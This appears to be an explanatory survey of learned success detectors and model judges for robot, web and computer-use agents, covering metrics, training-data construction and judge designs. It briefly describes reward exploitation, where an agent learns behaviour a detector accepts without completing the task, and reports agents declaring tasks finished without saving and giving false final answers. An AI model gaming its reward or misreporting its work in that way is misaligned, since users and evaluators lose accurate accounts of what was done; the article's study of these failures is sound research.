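# Learned success detectors for robots, web agents and computer-use agents

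## What is a learned success detector, and how is one scored?

A learned success detector is a model that takes a task instruction and observations of an attempt, and judges whether the attempt completed the task. The observations can be camera frames of a robot, screenshots of a computer, or the text and structure of a web page. The agent is the system that made the attempt, such as a control program that moves a robot arm or a language model that clicks and types in a browser. Researchers use a model as the judge largely because there are so many attempts to check. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) points out that a single robot-learning experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of attempts, and someone has to sort the successes from the failures before the results are of much use.

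Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write the detector as a function, V(g, τ) → r, in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. Here g is the goal in ordinary language, such as booking the cheapest flight between two cities on a given date. The trajectory τ is the recorded sequence of observations and actions in one attempt, alternating between screenshots and actions from the first screenshot to the last. The verdict r is 1 or 0 in the simplest case. Detectors for robots often use only the instruction and the frames, not the actions.

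### A robot arm, a web agent and a desktop agent

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, released a detector for robot arms that takes the instruction, ten frames from the attempt and the final frames from any other cameras, and predicts whether the robot accomplished the task. If the instruction is to push a peg into a hole and the arm drops the peg on the table, the failure is easy to detect. Navasardyan and colleagues list failures that look much more like success, such as a peg that goes almost all the way in or a gripper that looks closed but hasn't touched the part.

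In web tasks, a success detector judges from pages, and the appearance of the last page can mislead it. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes an attempt at a shopping task that ended on a screen showing cheap shoes. Its detector also read the page's accessibility tree, a text listing of page elements that browsers provide for screen readers. In the tree, the page was identified as a keyword search, although the task called for the shop's category page, and the listed prices were above the limit.

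In desktop tasks, an agent can also fail by not saving its work. If a user asks for a new heading in a document, the agent may type it and report that it has finished without saving the document. The screenshot then shows the new heading, but the file on the disk still has the old one. Even pressing Save may not be enough. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *GUI-HARVEST* that the task stays incomplete if a dialog box remains open afterwards.

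Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a real case of this kind in *Interactive Reward Agent*. A user asked for a picture to appear mirrored, and the agent flipped it in the image editor GIMP but stopped with the save dialog still open. The detector, which could run commands and inspect the program as well as look at screenshots, found the flip in GIMP's undo history and accepted the attempt because the instruction had not mentioned saving. The benchmark counted the attempt as a failure. The case is difficult partly because the detector's verdict is defensible on the wording alone, but people who ask for an edit usually expect to find it in the file later and rarely say so.

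A success can also fail to show on the screen. In another of Shi and colleagues' cases, the agent changed a spreadsheet through the command line and the open window did not refresh, so a detector given only screenshots returned a failure. Only 40 of the 321 attempts in their benchmark involve tasks that a screenshot can typically settle. For 192, the evidence is in an output file, and for the other 89 it is somewhere like a configuration file or a system setting.

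### Why a hand-written check is often unavailable

For some tasks, a short script is enough to determine whether an attempt succeeded. *AgentHorizon* (2026) reports that scripts in existing computer-use benchmarks check the address of the final page, a record in the database behind a website, or the contents of a file. Shi and colleagues write the script for a task T as F_T(S_env), where S_env is the actual state of the environment after the attempt. They write a learned detector that works from images as G(T, S_traj), where S_traj is the visual record of the attempt. Somebody has to write a new F for every task, while a single G can take any task that a person can put into words. However, G's input is only a visual record of the environment, not its actual state.

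For a physical robot there is usually no S_env to read. A program can check the contents of a file directly, but an ordinary kitchen has no sensor that tracks the position of a mug. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of equipment that earlier projects installed to measure the state, such as thermal cameras to track liquids, motion-capture systems to track objects, and accelerometers to detect whether a door was open. Each new task needed its own equipment, and a robot that depends on such equipment cannot learn in places without it.

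Open websites pose a similar problem. A benchmark that runs its own copy of a shop can query the shop's database, but on a live site the checker sees roughly what any customer sees. Some requirements are hard to check with code even with full access. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes dedicated checks as hard to write and validate when correctness depends on content, presentation or the internal state of one application. Other goals have no clear test at all. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) built the *MineDojo* tasks in the video game Minecraft, where a program can read the whole state of the world, but they had no simple rule for judging success on 1,560 of them, such as building a haunted house with a zombie inside.

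People can judge nearly all of these cases, but human judgment is slow and expensive. According to Singh and colleagues, a robot learning by trial and error passes through tens or even hundreds of thousands of states.

### What kind of model, and what kind of verdict

Most current detectors start from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Because a VLM is trained on a very large and varied collection of images and text, builders hope it already has some grasp of what "pick up the block" means, whatever the background or the shape of the gripper. They can then fine-tune the VLM, which means continuing its training on attempts that people have labelled, or prompt it with the task and the images. A judge is a success detector made by prompting a general model to assess a web or computer-use trajectory.

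The simplest output is yes or no, but many detectors output a probability instead. *TOPReward* (2026) gives a vision-language model the video so far and the statement that the video shows a robot completing the instruction. Its score is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True". Since this requires only the frames so far, it can run throughout the attempt. To turn a probability into yes or no, the builder picks a cutoff. A higher cutoff accepts fewer failures but rejects more successes. The detectors in *PAKT* (2026), which judge assembly tasks, use a cutoff of 0.85.

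A progress score measures how far the attempt got. The VLM from *RoboReward* (2026) returns a whole number from 1 to 5, and *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reproduces the scale in its prompt. A 1 means nothing relevant to the goal has changed, a 4 means the final state misses one minor requirement, and a 5 means it meets them all. A prompt in *D&A* (2026) instead calls for a percentage for every frame, which can fall because a robot can undo its work.

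The remaining option is to compare two moments or two attempts. A prompt in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) shows the model two neighbouring moments of one attempt and asks for +1 if the later moment is closer to the goal or −1 if it is further away, with no answer available for "unchanged". Other methods compare two whole attempts. People or a model choose the better of each pair, and a reward function r is trained to predict the choices, often through the Bradley–Terry model, in which attempt A beats attempt B with probability e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))). Comparison alone can't establish success, because the better of two attempts may still be a failure.

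Rosset and colleagues separate the outcome label, which records whether the user's goal was achieved, from a process score, which measures how well the agent acted given what it could control. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, counting only the criteria that turned out to apply. An agent that finds the right product but is then blocked by a login wall gets a full process score and fails on outcome. An agent that buys the right product but adds an unwanted warranty also fails on outcome, because the user now has something to undo. Navasardyan and colleagues argue that these richer outputs still depend on the basic ability to tell whether the task succeeded.

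### What people do with a verdict

One use of a success detector is to decide, during a task, whether the agent should stop or try again. A false positive, meaning a failed attempt that the detector classifies as a success, makes the agent stop too early. A false negative, meaning a successful attempt that the detector classifies as a failure, makes the agent repeat a task it has already completed. This wastes a minute when a robot is inserting a peg, but it could make a web agent place the same order twice.

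Verdicts also serve as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, an agent makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored higher. If the scores come from a detector, the agent learns to produce attempts that the detector accepts. This is nearly the same as completing the task, but the agent can also learn behaviour that the detector accepts and that does not complete the task. This is called reward exploitation, and Singh and colleagues were already designing against it in 2019. A gentler approach is filtering, which keeps only the accepted attempts and trains the agent to imitate them.

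The third job is evaluation. Developers report the share of attempts the detector accepts as the agent's success rate, and they compare agents by that rate. Navasardyan and colleagues complain that researchers typically treat the detector's verdict as ground truth in all of these roles and seldom examine the detector at length before using it. This is risky because the cases a detector meets in use may differ from those it was trained or tested on, a problem called distribution shift. A new camera angle or a new agent that behaves differently can be enough to cause it.

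### How the method developed

Singh and colleagues trained a separate image classifier for each task. The user supplied pictures of the finished state, and the classifier learned to tell them from pictures that the robot took while practising. The robot's reward was the logarithm of the classifier's success probability. Between 25 and 75 times per run, the robot showed the user the new picture with the highest score and asked whether it showed success. It chose the highest score because only pictures that score high can be false positives. After one to four hours of practice, the robots could drape a cloth, shelve a book or push a mug onto a coaster. Separate classifiers are still used for narrow tasks. *PAKT* trains one per assembly job, because a finished peg insertion looks nothing like a finished busbar.

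Fan and colleagues used a single model for many tasks. They trained MineCLIP on 640,000 pairs of short Minecraft clips and the words that YouTube narrators spoke over them, and it scores how well a clip matches a sentence. This score served as the reward for any goal in plain English. With a cutoff, it also worked as a success classifier, and it agreed almost perfectly with human labels on four tasks, such as digging a hole and finding an ocean. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) detected success by asking a VLM questions such as "Did the robot successfully insert the large gear?", a format they named SuccessVQA. They fine-tuned DeepMind's Flamingo model on human labels and compared it with classifiers that engineers had tuned for each gear task. For the medium gear, the special-purpose classifier's score fell from 98.4% on the usual camera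 to 53.1% on a camera at the back of the basket, while Flamingo's fell from 94.4% to 89.8%. Guessing gives 50% on this measure. But without fine-tuning, Flamingo did little better than guessing in the two other settings where Du and colleagues tried it. Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, fine-tuned a different VLM and also found that transfer from one environment to another was difficult.

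Prompting a general model with no extra training became practical soon afterwards. According to Rosset and colleagues, WebVoyager, a 2024 web-agent project, had GPT-4V judge success from screenshots and the agent's final answer, and WebJudge followed in 2025 with a pipeline that first selects the relevant screenshots. General models now also tend to beat specially trained ones on robot tasks, at least on *FailBench*. Among the 13 detectors tested, every one fine-tuned for robot failures scored below every general-purpose VLM except the smallest. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77.

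### Scoring a detector

To score a detector, researchers collect attempts with known outcomes, usually labeled by humans, and count how often the detector's verdicts match those outcomes. For example, if 30 of 100 attempts succeeded, and the detector accepts 24 of the successes and 14 of the 70 failures, its verdicts match 80 of the 100 outcomes.

| | Detector accepts | Detector rejects | Total |
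|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 24 (true positives) | 6 (false negatives) | 30 |
| Attempt failed | 14 (false positives) | 56 (true negatives) | 70 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

The **false positive rate** is the share of failures that the detector accepts, here 14 out of 70, or 20%. **Recall** is the share of successes that it accepts, 24 out of 30, or 80%. **Precision** is the share of accepted attempts that succeeded, 24 out of 38, or 63%. The detector judges 80% of successes and 80% of failures correctly, but more than a third of the attempts it accepts are failures because failures outnumber successes 70 to 30. Some papers combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 71% here.

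Plain accuracy is 80 correct verdicts out of 100. It can be misleading because 70 of these attempts are failures, so a detector that rejected everything would score 70%. **Balanced accuracy** avoids this by averaging the share of successes judged correctly (80%) and the share of failures judged correctly (56 out of 70, also 80%). This detector still scores 80%, but one that rejects everything scores 50%, the same as guessing.

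Shi and colleagues tested a judge that behaved much like that lazy detector. The judge came from WebRL, a training system for web agents, and it accepted only one of their 321 desktop attempts. That attempt had succeeded, so the judge's precision was 100%, but it rejected the other 170 successes, which works out to a balanced accuracy of 50.3%.

**Cohen's kappa** measures agreement between two raters, here the detector and the human labels, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. The detector accepts 38% of attempts and the people count 30% as successes. If the two had nothing to do with each other, they would both call an attempt a success 0.38 × 0.30 = 11.4% of the time, and both call it a failure 0.62 × 0.70 = 43.4% of the time. That gives 54.8% agreement by luck. The actual agreement is 80%, so

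κ = (0.800 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548) ≈ 0.56,

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa depends on the mix of attempts as well as on the detector. With the same 80% on each side but only 10 successes in the hundred, it would fall to about 0.35, so kappas from different test sets do not compare cleanly.

All of these figures need a fixed cutoff. For detectors that output a probability, researchers often add the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Chen reports an AUROC of 0.993 for RoboJev, along with 95.2% balanced accuracy, on 268 held-out attempts by one model of robot arm. In Du and colleagues' simulated household, human raters disagreed often enough that the researchers put human-level balanced accuracy at around 88%. A detector that scored much higher would mostly be matching the quirks of the labels.

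*CUA-Universe* (2026) checked its judge against human labels in 16 applications. The judge scores each attempt and accepts those that score 0.75 or more. The researchers drew 30 accepted and 30 rejected attempts from each application, and three annotators labelled them without seeing the judge's scores. Of the 480 accepted attempts, 475 were full successes, a precision of 99.0%, and the other five were partial successes. Of the 480 rejected attempts, 25 were full successes.

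The researchers call the resulting 5.2% a false-negative rate, but they divided by the number of rejected attempts. The usual rate divides by the number of successes, so it is worth checking which one a paper reports. The half-and-half sample did not match the mix of attempts in practice, so they reweighted the counts by each application's true acceptance rate. This gave 97.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.94. On the Landis–Koch scale, a conventional set of labels for kappa, 0.94 is "almost perfect" and the 0.56 from the hundred attempts is "moderate".

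## How is a success detector for robots trained?

Training a success detector for robots mostly means turning recorded attempts into questions with known answers and fine-tuning a VLM on them. Du and colleagues did this for SuccessVQA. Later detectors keep much of this procedure and differ mainly in how their builders obtain failed attempts, which are scarce.

### From a marked frame to a verdict

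Human raters label each recording by deciding whether the robot completed the task and, if it did, marking the frame where that happened. When several raters label the same recording, the majority decides the outcome, and the moment of success is the median of the frames marked by those who saw a success. For example, if two raters mark frames 400 and 420 and a third sees a failure, the attempt counts as a success from frame 410 onwards, unless the robot later undoes its work, such as by pulling out a gear it had inserted.

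Software then cuts the recording into non-overlapping clips of 211 frames, about seven seconds each, and keeps one frame per second, which leaves eight frames per clip. Du and colleagues chose this length because Flamingo was originally trained on eight-frame clips. Each clip gets the yes-or-no question about its task, and the answer is "yes" if the clip ends with the task done and "no" otherwise. One successful recording therefore supplies both kinds of answer. If an arm inserts a gear ten seconds into a 21-second recording, the first clip gets a "no" and the next two get a "yes".

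Du and colleagues fine-tuned the parts of Flamingo that process images and kept its language layers frozen. Later developers have mostly frozen the image encoder and trained the language part instead.

The labelling took a lot of work. Human operators recorded 101,789 demonstrations of the six gear tasks, and annotators labelled each recording for all six tasks. The household data consisted of 546,887 attempts, which yielded 1.4 million clips.

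Each answer covers only seven seconds, so Du and colleagues also needed a rule for combining the answers into a verdict on the whole attempt. They used a different rule in each setting. On the gear tasks, the detector judges the state of the basket in only the first and last clips, and the attempt counts as a success if the first answer is "no" and the last is "yes". Requiring a "no" at the start keeps the robot from getting credit for a gear that was already in place, but it also counts an attempt as a failure if the robot finishes within the first seven seconds.

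In the simulated household, some tasks leave no visible trace. After an agent hits a candle with a pillow, for example, the last frames may show an ordinary room. An attempt therefore counts as a success if the detector outputs "yes" on any clip, which gives the detector several chances to produce a false positive. Household attempts average 2.6 clips. If the detector wrongly accepted 5% of clips and its errors were independent, it would accept about 14% of failed attempts with three clips.

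### Making failures out of successes

A success detector needs examples of failure, but most robot recordings contain none. The largest public collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot, pooled from many laboratories. People recorded them to teach robots by imitation, so nearly all of them show the task succeeding. If a detector were trained only on these, almost every example would have the same label.

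The gear data avoided this problem because annotators labelled every recording for all six tasks, so a recording of an operator inserting the small gear also served as a failed attempt at inserting the large one. Few datasets have such labels, and real failures are hard to collect. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guardian* that running a robot until it fails takes time and can be unsafe, and that sorting failures by hand is laborious and tends to give little variety.

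*RoboReward* generalises the idea behind the gear labels by keeping the video of a success and changing the instruction. In one example, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, and the video scores 5 on the paper's scale when paired with its original instruction. If the instruction is changed to placing the pepper on the shelf, the same video counts as partial progress, because the robot handled the pepper. If it is changed to cleaning the pot, the video counts as no success. Since the video is the same each time, the model can label all three cases correctly only by using the instruction.

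To rewrite the instructions, a VLM first describes the video in detail, and a language model uses the description to propose instructions that the video satisfies only partly or not at all. Another VLM then discards any example whose instruction doesn't fit the scene or whose score doesn't match the rubric. On the rubric, a 2 means a small but insufficient change towards the goal, and a 3 means good progress that still violates a major requirement or several requirements.

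The researchers also cut successful videos short and leave the instruction unchanged. If the pepper video stops while the gripper is still carrying the pepper, it shows an unfinished attempt. A video cut near the end may already show the finished task, so the same VLM check has to catch those cases.

This pipeline is too slow and complicated to run while a robot is learning, so the researchers used it once to produce 45,072 training examples. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-VL on these examples, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Each fine-tuned model scores an attempt on its own in one step. The training data also includes real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people give robots tasks and score how far each attempt got.

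To find out which ingredients mattered, the researchers retrained the 4-billion-parameter model without some of them. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's 1-to-5 score and the correct one. A model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common.

| Training of the 4B model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena attempts only |
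|---|---|---|
| No robot training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Full data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clipped videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training without the manufactured failures made the model much worse than it was before training, probably because almost every video from outside RoboArena then had a score of 5. Adding failures made by changing the instructions brought the error back to roughly its level before training. Only changed instructions and clipping together reduced it further.

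The right-hand column, however, shows that training on manufactured failures made almost no difference on RoboArena, where the failures are real. The researchers conclude that real failures from a single type of robot don't cover what goes wrong on others, and that manufactured failures supply what is missing. This may be right, but the rest of the benchmark consists of demonstrations whose failures came from the same pipeline as the manufactured training failures. People checked every test example, but a model trained on changed instructions and clipped videos still has an advantage when it is tested on them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether manufactured failures help a detector recognise real failures on an unfamiliar robot.

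### Making a robot fail on purpose

Pacaud and colleagues produce more realistic failures by interfering with the robot's movement. In a simulator, they take a successful attempt and spoil one step. The gripper may reach the object without closing, close just beside it, pick up the wrong object, or leave the right one in the wrong place.

Real recordings can't be replayed with a different movement. Pacaud and colleagues considered editing the images but judged current models too unreliable about physics. Instead, they create failures by changing the instruction, sometimes by only a preposition, or by replacing the final picture with the starting one so that nothing seems to have happened. They also create extra successes by reversing recordings. For example, swapping the first and last pictures of a robot opening a drawer shows a robot closing one. Reversal added about 20% to their successful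 real recordings.

The resulting collection has about 36,900 examples, split evenly between successes and failures. Some examples are about plans, because Pacaud and colleagues' detector, Guardian, also checks a robot's list of intended steps before the robot moves. To see whether the simulated failures were realistic, they ran an existing robot control program on 92 simulated tasks and classified three of its failures per task by hand. The mix of failure types was similar to that in the simulated failures. This check covers only the simulated half of the data.

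Pacaud and colleagues tested the effect of Guardian's training data on three sets of real attempts that it had not trained on. The starting model, InternVL3, judged 65%, 73% and 75% of them correctly. Training on simulated failures alone changed these figures to 69%, 72% and 66%, a clear drop on the third set. Training on altered real recordings alone gave 71%, 68% and 77%. Training on both gave 78%, 83% and 85%, a gain of at least 10 points on each set, while neither kind of data alone gained more than 6 points on any set. Some of the combined gain may come from having more data, since the combined set is also the largest and accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples.

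Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, object to manufactured failures more generally. When a success video is paired with a new instruction to serve as a failure example, it still shows no physical mistakes, such as a dropped object. They call such examples pseudo-failures and generate physical failures in simulation instead.

Their software places an object and a container at random positions on a table and plans the movement in five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. It can then sabotage a particular phase:

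- Planning the path with collision avoidance switched off makes the arm hit the table or the object.
- Shifting the grasp target makes the gripper close on air.
- Adding random rotations while the arm carries the object makes it fall.
- Adding noise to the joints gives a jittery attempt that still succeeds, but with a reduced score.
- Planning a new path after a collision gives an attempt that goes wrong and then recovers.

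Undisturbed successes make up the sixth type. Automatic checks discard episodes in which the object ends up somewhere implausible.

The simulator tracks where everything is, so the software can score every frame from 0 to 1 without an annotator. When the robot drops the object, the score rises until the drop and then gradually falls. When the robot recovers from a collision, the score dips and rises again. *RoboReward* has only one score per video, so it can't train a model to identify the moment an attempt went wrong.

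Fang and colleagues trained their model on part of a collection of 27,000 episodes, which also includes real successes and failures. Removing all the failures from the training data raised the average error per frame from 0.081 to 0.131. The test episodes come from the same collection, so this result has the same weakness as the one in *RoboReward*. The error was 0.096 with the current frame alone, lowest with two earlier frames added, and slightly higher again with a third.

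Simulated failures show a robot physically failing at a task, whereas changing an instruction only makes it mismatch the video, but someone has to build the simulation. Fang and colleagues' pipeline covers picking up and putting down objects, and they leave tool use and longer tasks to future work. Changing the instruction works on any existing video.

### Learning which of two attempts went better

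Robots produce many real failures as they practise, but these usually have no progress scores, and they are harder to score than demonstrations. For a demonstration, a builder can assume that progress rises evenly, so the fourth of eight frames is 50% done. But if a robot drops a marker while carrying it to a pen holder, it is unclear what percentage the frame after the drop should get.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, avoid the question by comparing attempts. A demonstration is better than a failed attempt at the same task, and nobody has to say by how much. Their model, which also builds on Qwen3-VL, reads an instruction and two videos and learns from a sum of three penalties:

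L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

The first term is the penalty for choosing the wrong video. After the model has read both, a small network turns its internal state into a single number s, and σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) is the predicted probability that video 1 is better. The penalty is

L_pref = −log σ(s) if video 1 is better, and −log(1 − σ(s)) if video 2 is better.

If the model gives video 1 a 90% chance, the penalty is 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. This model evaluates the two attempts together, whereas the Bradley–Terry model scores each one separately.

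The term L_prog trains the model to estimate progress in each frame of one video. For a demonstration, the target for frame t out of n is t/n. L_succ trains it to predict whether the task is complete, with a target of 0 for every frame except the last. Operators sometimes keep recording after the robot has finished, which would make these targets wrong. Liang and colleagues therefore looked at ten recordings from each source to work out where the task ended.

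A failed attempt without a score has no progress targets, so it contributes to training only through L_pref. The software pairs it with a demonstration of the same task and marks the demonstration as better. Someone still has to know that the attempt failed, so these failures are not entirely unlabelled, but Liang and colleagues avoid having to score them.

Two other kinds of training pair come from recordings of successes. The first combines videos of two different tasks with the instruction for only one of them. The video that matches the instruction is labelled as better, and the other gets a target of zero progress in every frame. The second combines a clip that plays forwards with a version that runs backwards for part of the way. The partly reversed version is labelled as worse and gets falling progress targets, which teaches the model that a robot can undo its work. Every video is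 reduced to eight frames before training, because the model might otherwise learn to prefer the longer one.

Liang and colleagues trained versions with and without the comparisons to see what they add, then tested them on recordings from outside the training data. The version that learned only progress looked good on successful attempts, where its scores rose closely with time (correlation 0.93). However, its final scores were only 0.08 higher for successes than for failures, on a scale from 0 to 1. It seems to have learned mostly that later frames deserve higher scores.

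Adding comparisons, still without any failed attempts in the data, widened the gap to 0.24, and adding real failures widened it to 0.32. Kendall's τ, which measures whether a model puts failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order, rose from 0.31 to 0.54 with comparisons and to 0.64 with real failures. A τ of 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. The correlation with time hardly moved, so a builder who checked only that measure would have seen no reason to collect failures.

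This approach depends on starting from a pretrained VLM. When Liang and colleagues trained a smaller network the same way, but without a VLM's general knowledge, its τ was 0.01.

### A probability from two words

Chen set a narrower goal for RoboJev, which outputs a single probability that the whole attempt succeeded. Like *TOPReward*, RoboJev relies on the word that a VLM is about to write, here "true" or "false". The VLM gives every possible next word a raw score before it picks one. RoboJev reads the scores z₁ for "true" and z₀ for "false" and stops there, without writing anything. The probability of success is

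p = e^((z₁ + b₁)/T) / (e^((z₀ + b₀)/T) + e^((z₁ + b₁)/T)).

The temperature T makes the probabilities more or less extreme, and b₀ and b₁ can tilt them towards one answer. If "true" scores 2 points higher than "false", the probability of "true" is 88% at a temperature of 1 and 90% at the released setting of 0.9. The released values of b₀ and b₁ are around 0.0001, so they have practically no effect.

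These adjustments are meant to calibrate the detector's probabilities. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 of every 100 attempts that it rates 80% likely to have succeeded did succeed. Chen tried temperatures from 0.25 to 5.20 and kept the one that best fitted a set of labelled attempts. A temperature that suits one set of robots may not suit another. The average gap between RoboJev's probabilities and the actual success rates grew from 3 percentage points on a familiar robot to 15 on unfamiliar ones.

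RoboJev's training data contained 52,598 episodes. More than half came from the collection that Liang and colleagues released, including nearly 10,000 that originated in *RoboReward*. Another 10,216 were recordings that hobbyists and laboratories had posted online, which Chen labeled using other AI models. An episode stayed in the data only if two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, both put the chance of success at 90% or more, or both put it at 10% or less. If Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had also judged the episode and disagreed, Chen dropped it. The training target was the average of the models' probabilities.

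This takes far less human time than SuccessVQA did. But the filter tends to keep the easy cases, and it can't catch mistakes that all the models share, a risk that Chen acknowledges. Chen also used shortened videos and mismatched instructions as examples of failure. These have a weight of 0.5 instead of the usual 1, partly because a shortened video might still satisfy a short instruction.

Fine-tuning on particular robots can damage what the model could do before, so Chen added a second penalty. For one training example it is

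L = w · CE(y, q) + λ · a · KL(q₀ ‖ q).

CE, the cross-entropy, is the usual penalty for a wrong answer. Here y is the correct label, q is the model's current prediction and w is the weight of the example. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much q differs from q₀, the model's prediction before robot training. The switch a is 1 for the research recordings and 0 for the rest, and λ is 1. The AUROC on unfamiliar laboratories and robots was 0.847 without the anchor and 0.890 with it. Chen trained each version only once, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

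### What training adds to a prompt

An alternative to training a detector is to ask a general model. Liang and colleagues compared their detector with two methods that need no training, *TOPReward* and GVL. GVL shows a general model the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks how far along the task is in each one. If the frames were in order, the model could score well by counting upwards, much as the version trained on progress alone did.

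In 2023, prompting a model was hardly a workable alternative to fine-tuning it. Without fine-tuning, Flamingo scored 50% at detecting success in videos that people had filmed with head-mounted cameras while doing everyday tasks, and four examples in the prompt raised this only to 52%. Fine-tuning raised the score to 62% on new videos, but the fine-tuned model scored 99% on its training videos, so it had mostly memorised them.

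General models have since caught up considerably. On the *RoboReward* benchmark, GPT-5 mini had an average error of 0.691 with no robot training, against 0.665 for the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model. Chen's comparison isolates the effect of training better because it tested the same model on the same images before and after. Training raised balanced accuracy from 88% to 95% on the type of robot in the training data, but on unfamiliar laboratories and robots the model did at least as well before training. Training seems to help mainly when the builder knows which robot the detector will watch. A builder who only prompts a model still needs some labelled attempts to choose a cutoff and check whether the detector works.

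Training also affects speed, though less directly. RoboJev takes 0.26 seconds per verdict on a single high-end graphics processor. At a rental price of $2.69 an hour, 1,000 verdicts cost about 19 cents, not counting video downloading and decoding or idle processor time. Most of that speed comes from reading two scores instead of writing text, and *TOPReward* reads a score in much the same way without any training.

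A model takes much longer to answer if it first reasons in writing. Pacaud and colleagues trained a version of Guardian on written explanations averaging 118 tokens (word fragments). A larger model wrote these after being given the true positions of the objects and the reason for each failure. This version took 4.3 seconds per judgment instead of 0.68, and accuracy on completed steps rose from 80% to 83%. A third version was trained both with and without the explanations but gave only the answer in use. It reached 81% on completed steps at the original speed. On plans it kept most of the gain, scoring 83% against 78% for the version trained without explanations. Training on explanations can therefore provide some of the benefit of reasoning without slowing the model's judgments.

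The computing for training costs little. RoboJev took about five and a half hours on seven processors, which would cost roughly $100 at the same rental price, and Guardian took six hours on four. Data costs more, and how much a small dataset helps depends on the starting model. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the general Qwen3-VL model on RoboFAC, a collection of 11,000 robot successes and failures. Afterwards, its final scores for the two differed by less than 0.01. Their own detector, which had already been trained on a million recordings, had a gap of 0.14 before fine-tuning on RoboFAC and 0.30 after.

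## How does a model judge whether a web or computer task was completed?

Most judges of web and computer tasks are general-purpose models with no extra training, so their designs differ mainly in the evidence the model receives. In 2024 that evidence was often a single screenshot, while a judge from 2026 may open files and query databases after the agent has finished.

### One screenshot, or all of them

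*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents two designs for a judge that receives the instruction, the list of the agent's actions and, in most experiments, only the last screenshot. One design gives these inputs to GPT-4V, which writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. In the other, an image model describes the screenshot, and a text-only model reads the description and judges whether the task was completed. The second design can run entirely on openly available models, and a person can read the description to find the source of a wrong verdict.

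Open image models described screenshots poorly at the time, so Pan and colleagues fine-tuned one on 1,263 screenshots paired with descriptions. GPT-4V drafted the descriptions, and people removed or corrected the bad ones. The image model does not receive the user's instruction, because knowing the task made it more likely to describe relevant things that were not on the screen.

The last page often lacks the information needed to judge whether the task was completed. If a user asks for the cheapest direct flight and the attempt ends on the payment form, the form shows one flight and its price, but not whether a cheaper one was available. Pan and colleagues added earlier screenshots in preliminary experiments and found no improvement, probably because 2024 models handled long inputs badly.

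The judge from *WebVoyager* (2024) gets every screenshot, or the last 30 if there are too many, together with the agent's final answer. It does not get the list of actions. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, found two problems with this input. Long attempts overwhelm the model with screenshots, and OpenAI's web agent Operator often produced more than 100 per task. The agent's answer can also be false. In one of their examples, a user wanted to see Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, and the agent's list included cars in Wisconsin and California. Xue and colleagues think answers like this are a main reason the judge accepts so many failed attempts.

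### Picking out the screenshots that matter

WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built in response, works in three steps:

1. **Key points.** A model reads the task and lists the requirements that it states outright. The prompt forbids adding unstated ones. Words such as "cheapest" or "latest" become a requirement to use the website's sort function.
2. **Key screenshots.** The model looks at each screenshot separately, describes it, and scores from 1 to 5 how much it matters as evidence. Screenshots that score 3 or more go through to the last step.
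3. **Verdict.** The model gets the task, the key points, the chosen screenshots with its notes on them, and the full list of actions. It then answers "success" or "failure".

In one test case, a user asked for used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012, sorted by highest price, and Operator set the filter to 2001–2012. The key points would include the years and the sorting, and the screenshot with the filter panel should score high enough to reach the last step. The verdict should then be "failure", because the prompt requires the filter to match the requested range exactly and uses this pair of ranges as an example.

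The rules in the prompt decide what counts as success. An agent fails if it types all of the requirements into a search box, since a search can't guarantee that every result meets them, but it succeeds if it sets the right filters and finds nothing. These rules are reasonable for a benchmark that tests navigation, though a user who got the right car through the search box would probably be satisfied. Xue and colleagues also wrote a more general prompt, without the worked examples, for other benchmarks.

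WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer, partly because some answers are false and partly because some agents don't give any. As a result, it can fail to notice when an agent finds the information but doesn't pass it on. An annotator who worked for Rosset and colleagues described a case of this kind. The agent had opened the right transit page and extracted the names of the Brooklyn neighbourhood maps, so the screenshots alone would have looked like a success, but its answer to the user did not contain the list.

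The second step also needs one model call per screenshot, which gets expensive for long attempts. Xue and colleagues therefore trained a small model, WebJudge-7B, to do only that step. They trained it on scores that four larger models gave to screenshots from three agents, and tested it on three other agents. A large model still lists the key points and gives the verdict, so each attempt needs only two calls to the large model.

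### A rubric written before anyone looks at the attempt

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft Research, judges whether a task was completed from the screenshots, the actions and the final answer. It divides this evidence among many narrow questions so that no single model call has to process the whole recording. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon.

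A model first writes a rubric from the task alone, assigning points to each criterion. For a task that involves buying a recommended face wash, the criteria include identifying the product, finding it on Amazon and moving through the purchase. The model then scores the attempt a first time, using only the agent's actions and text.
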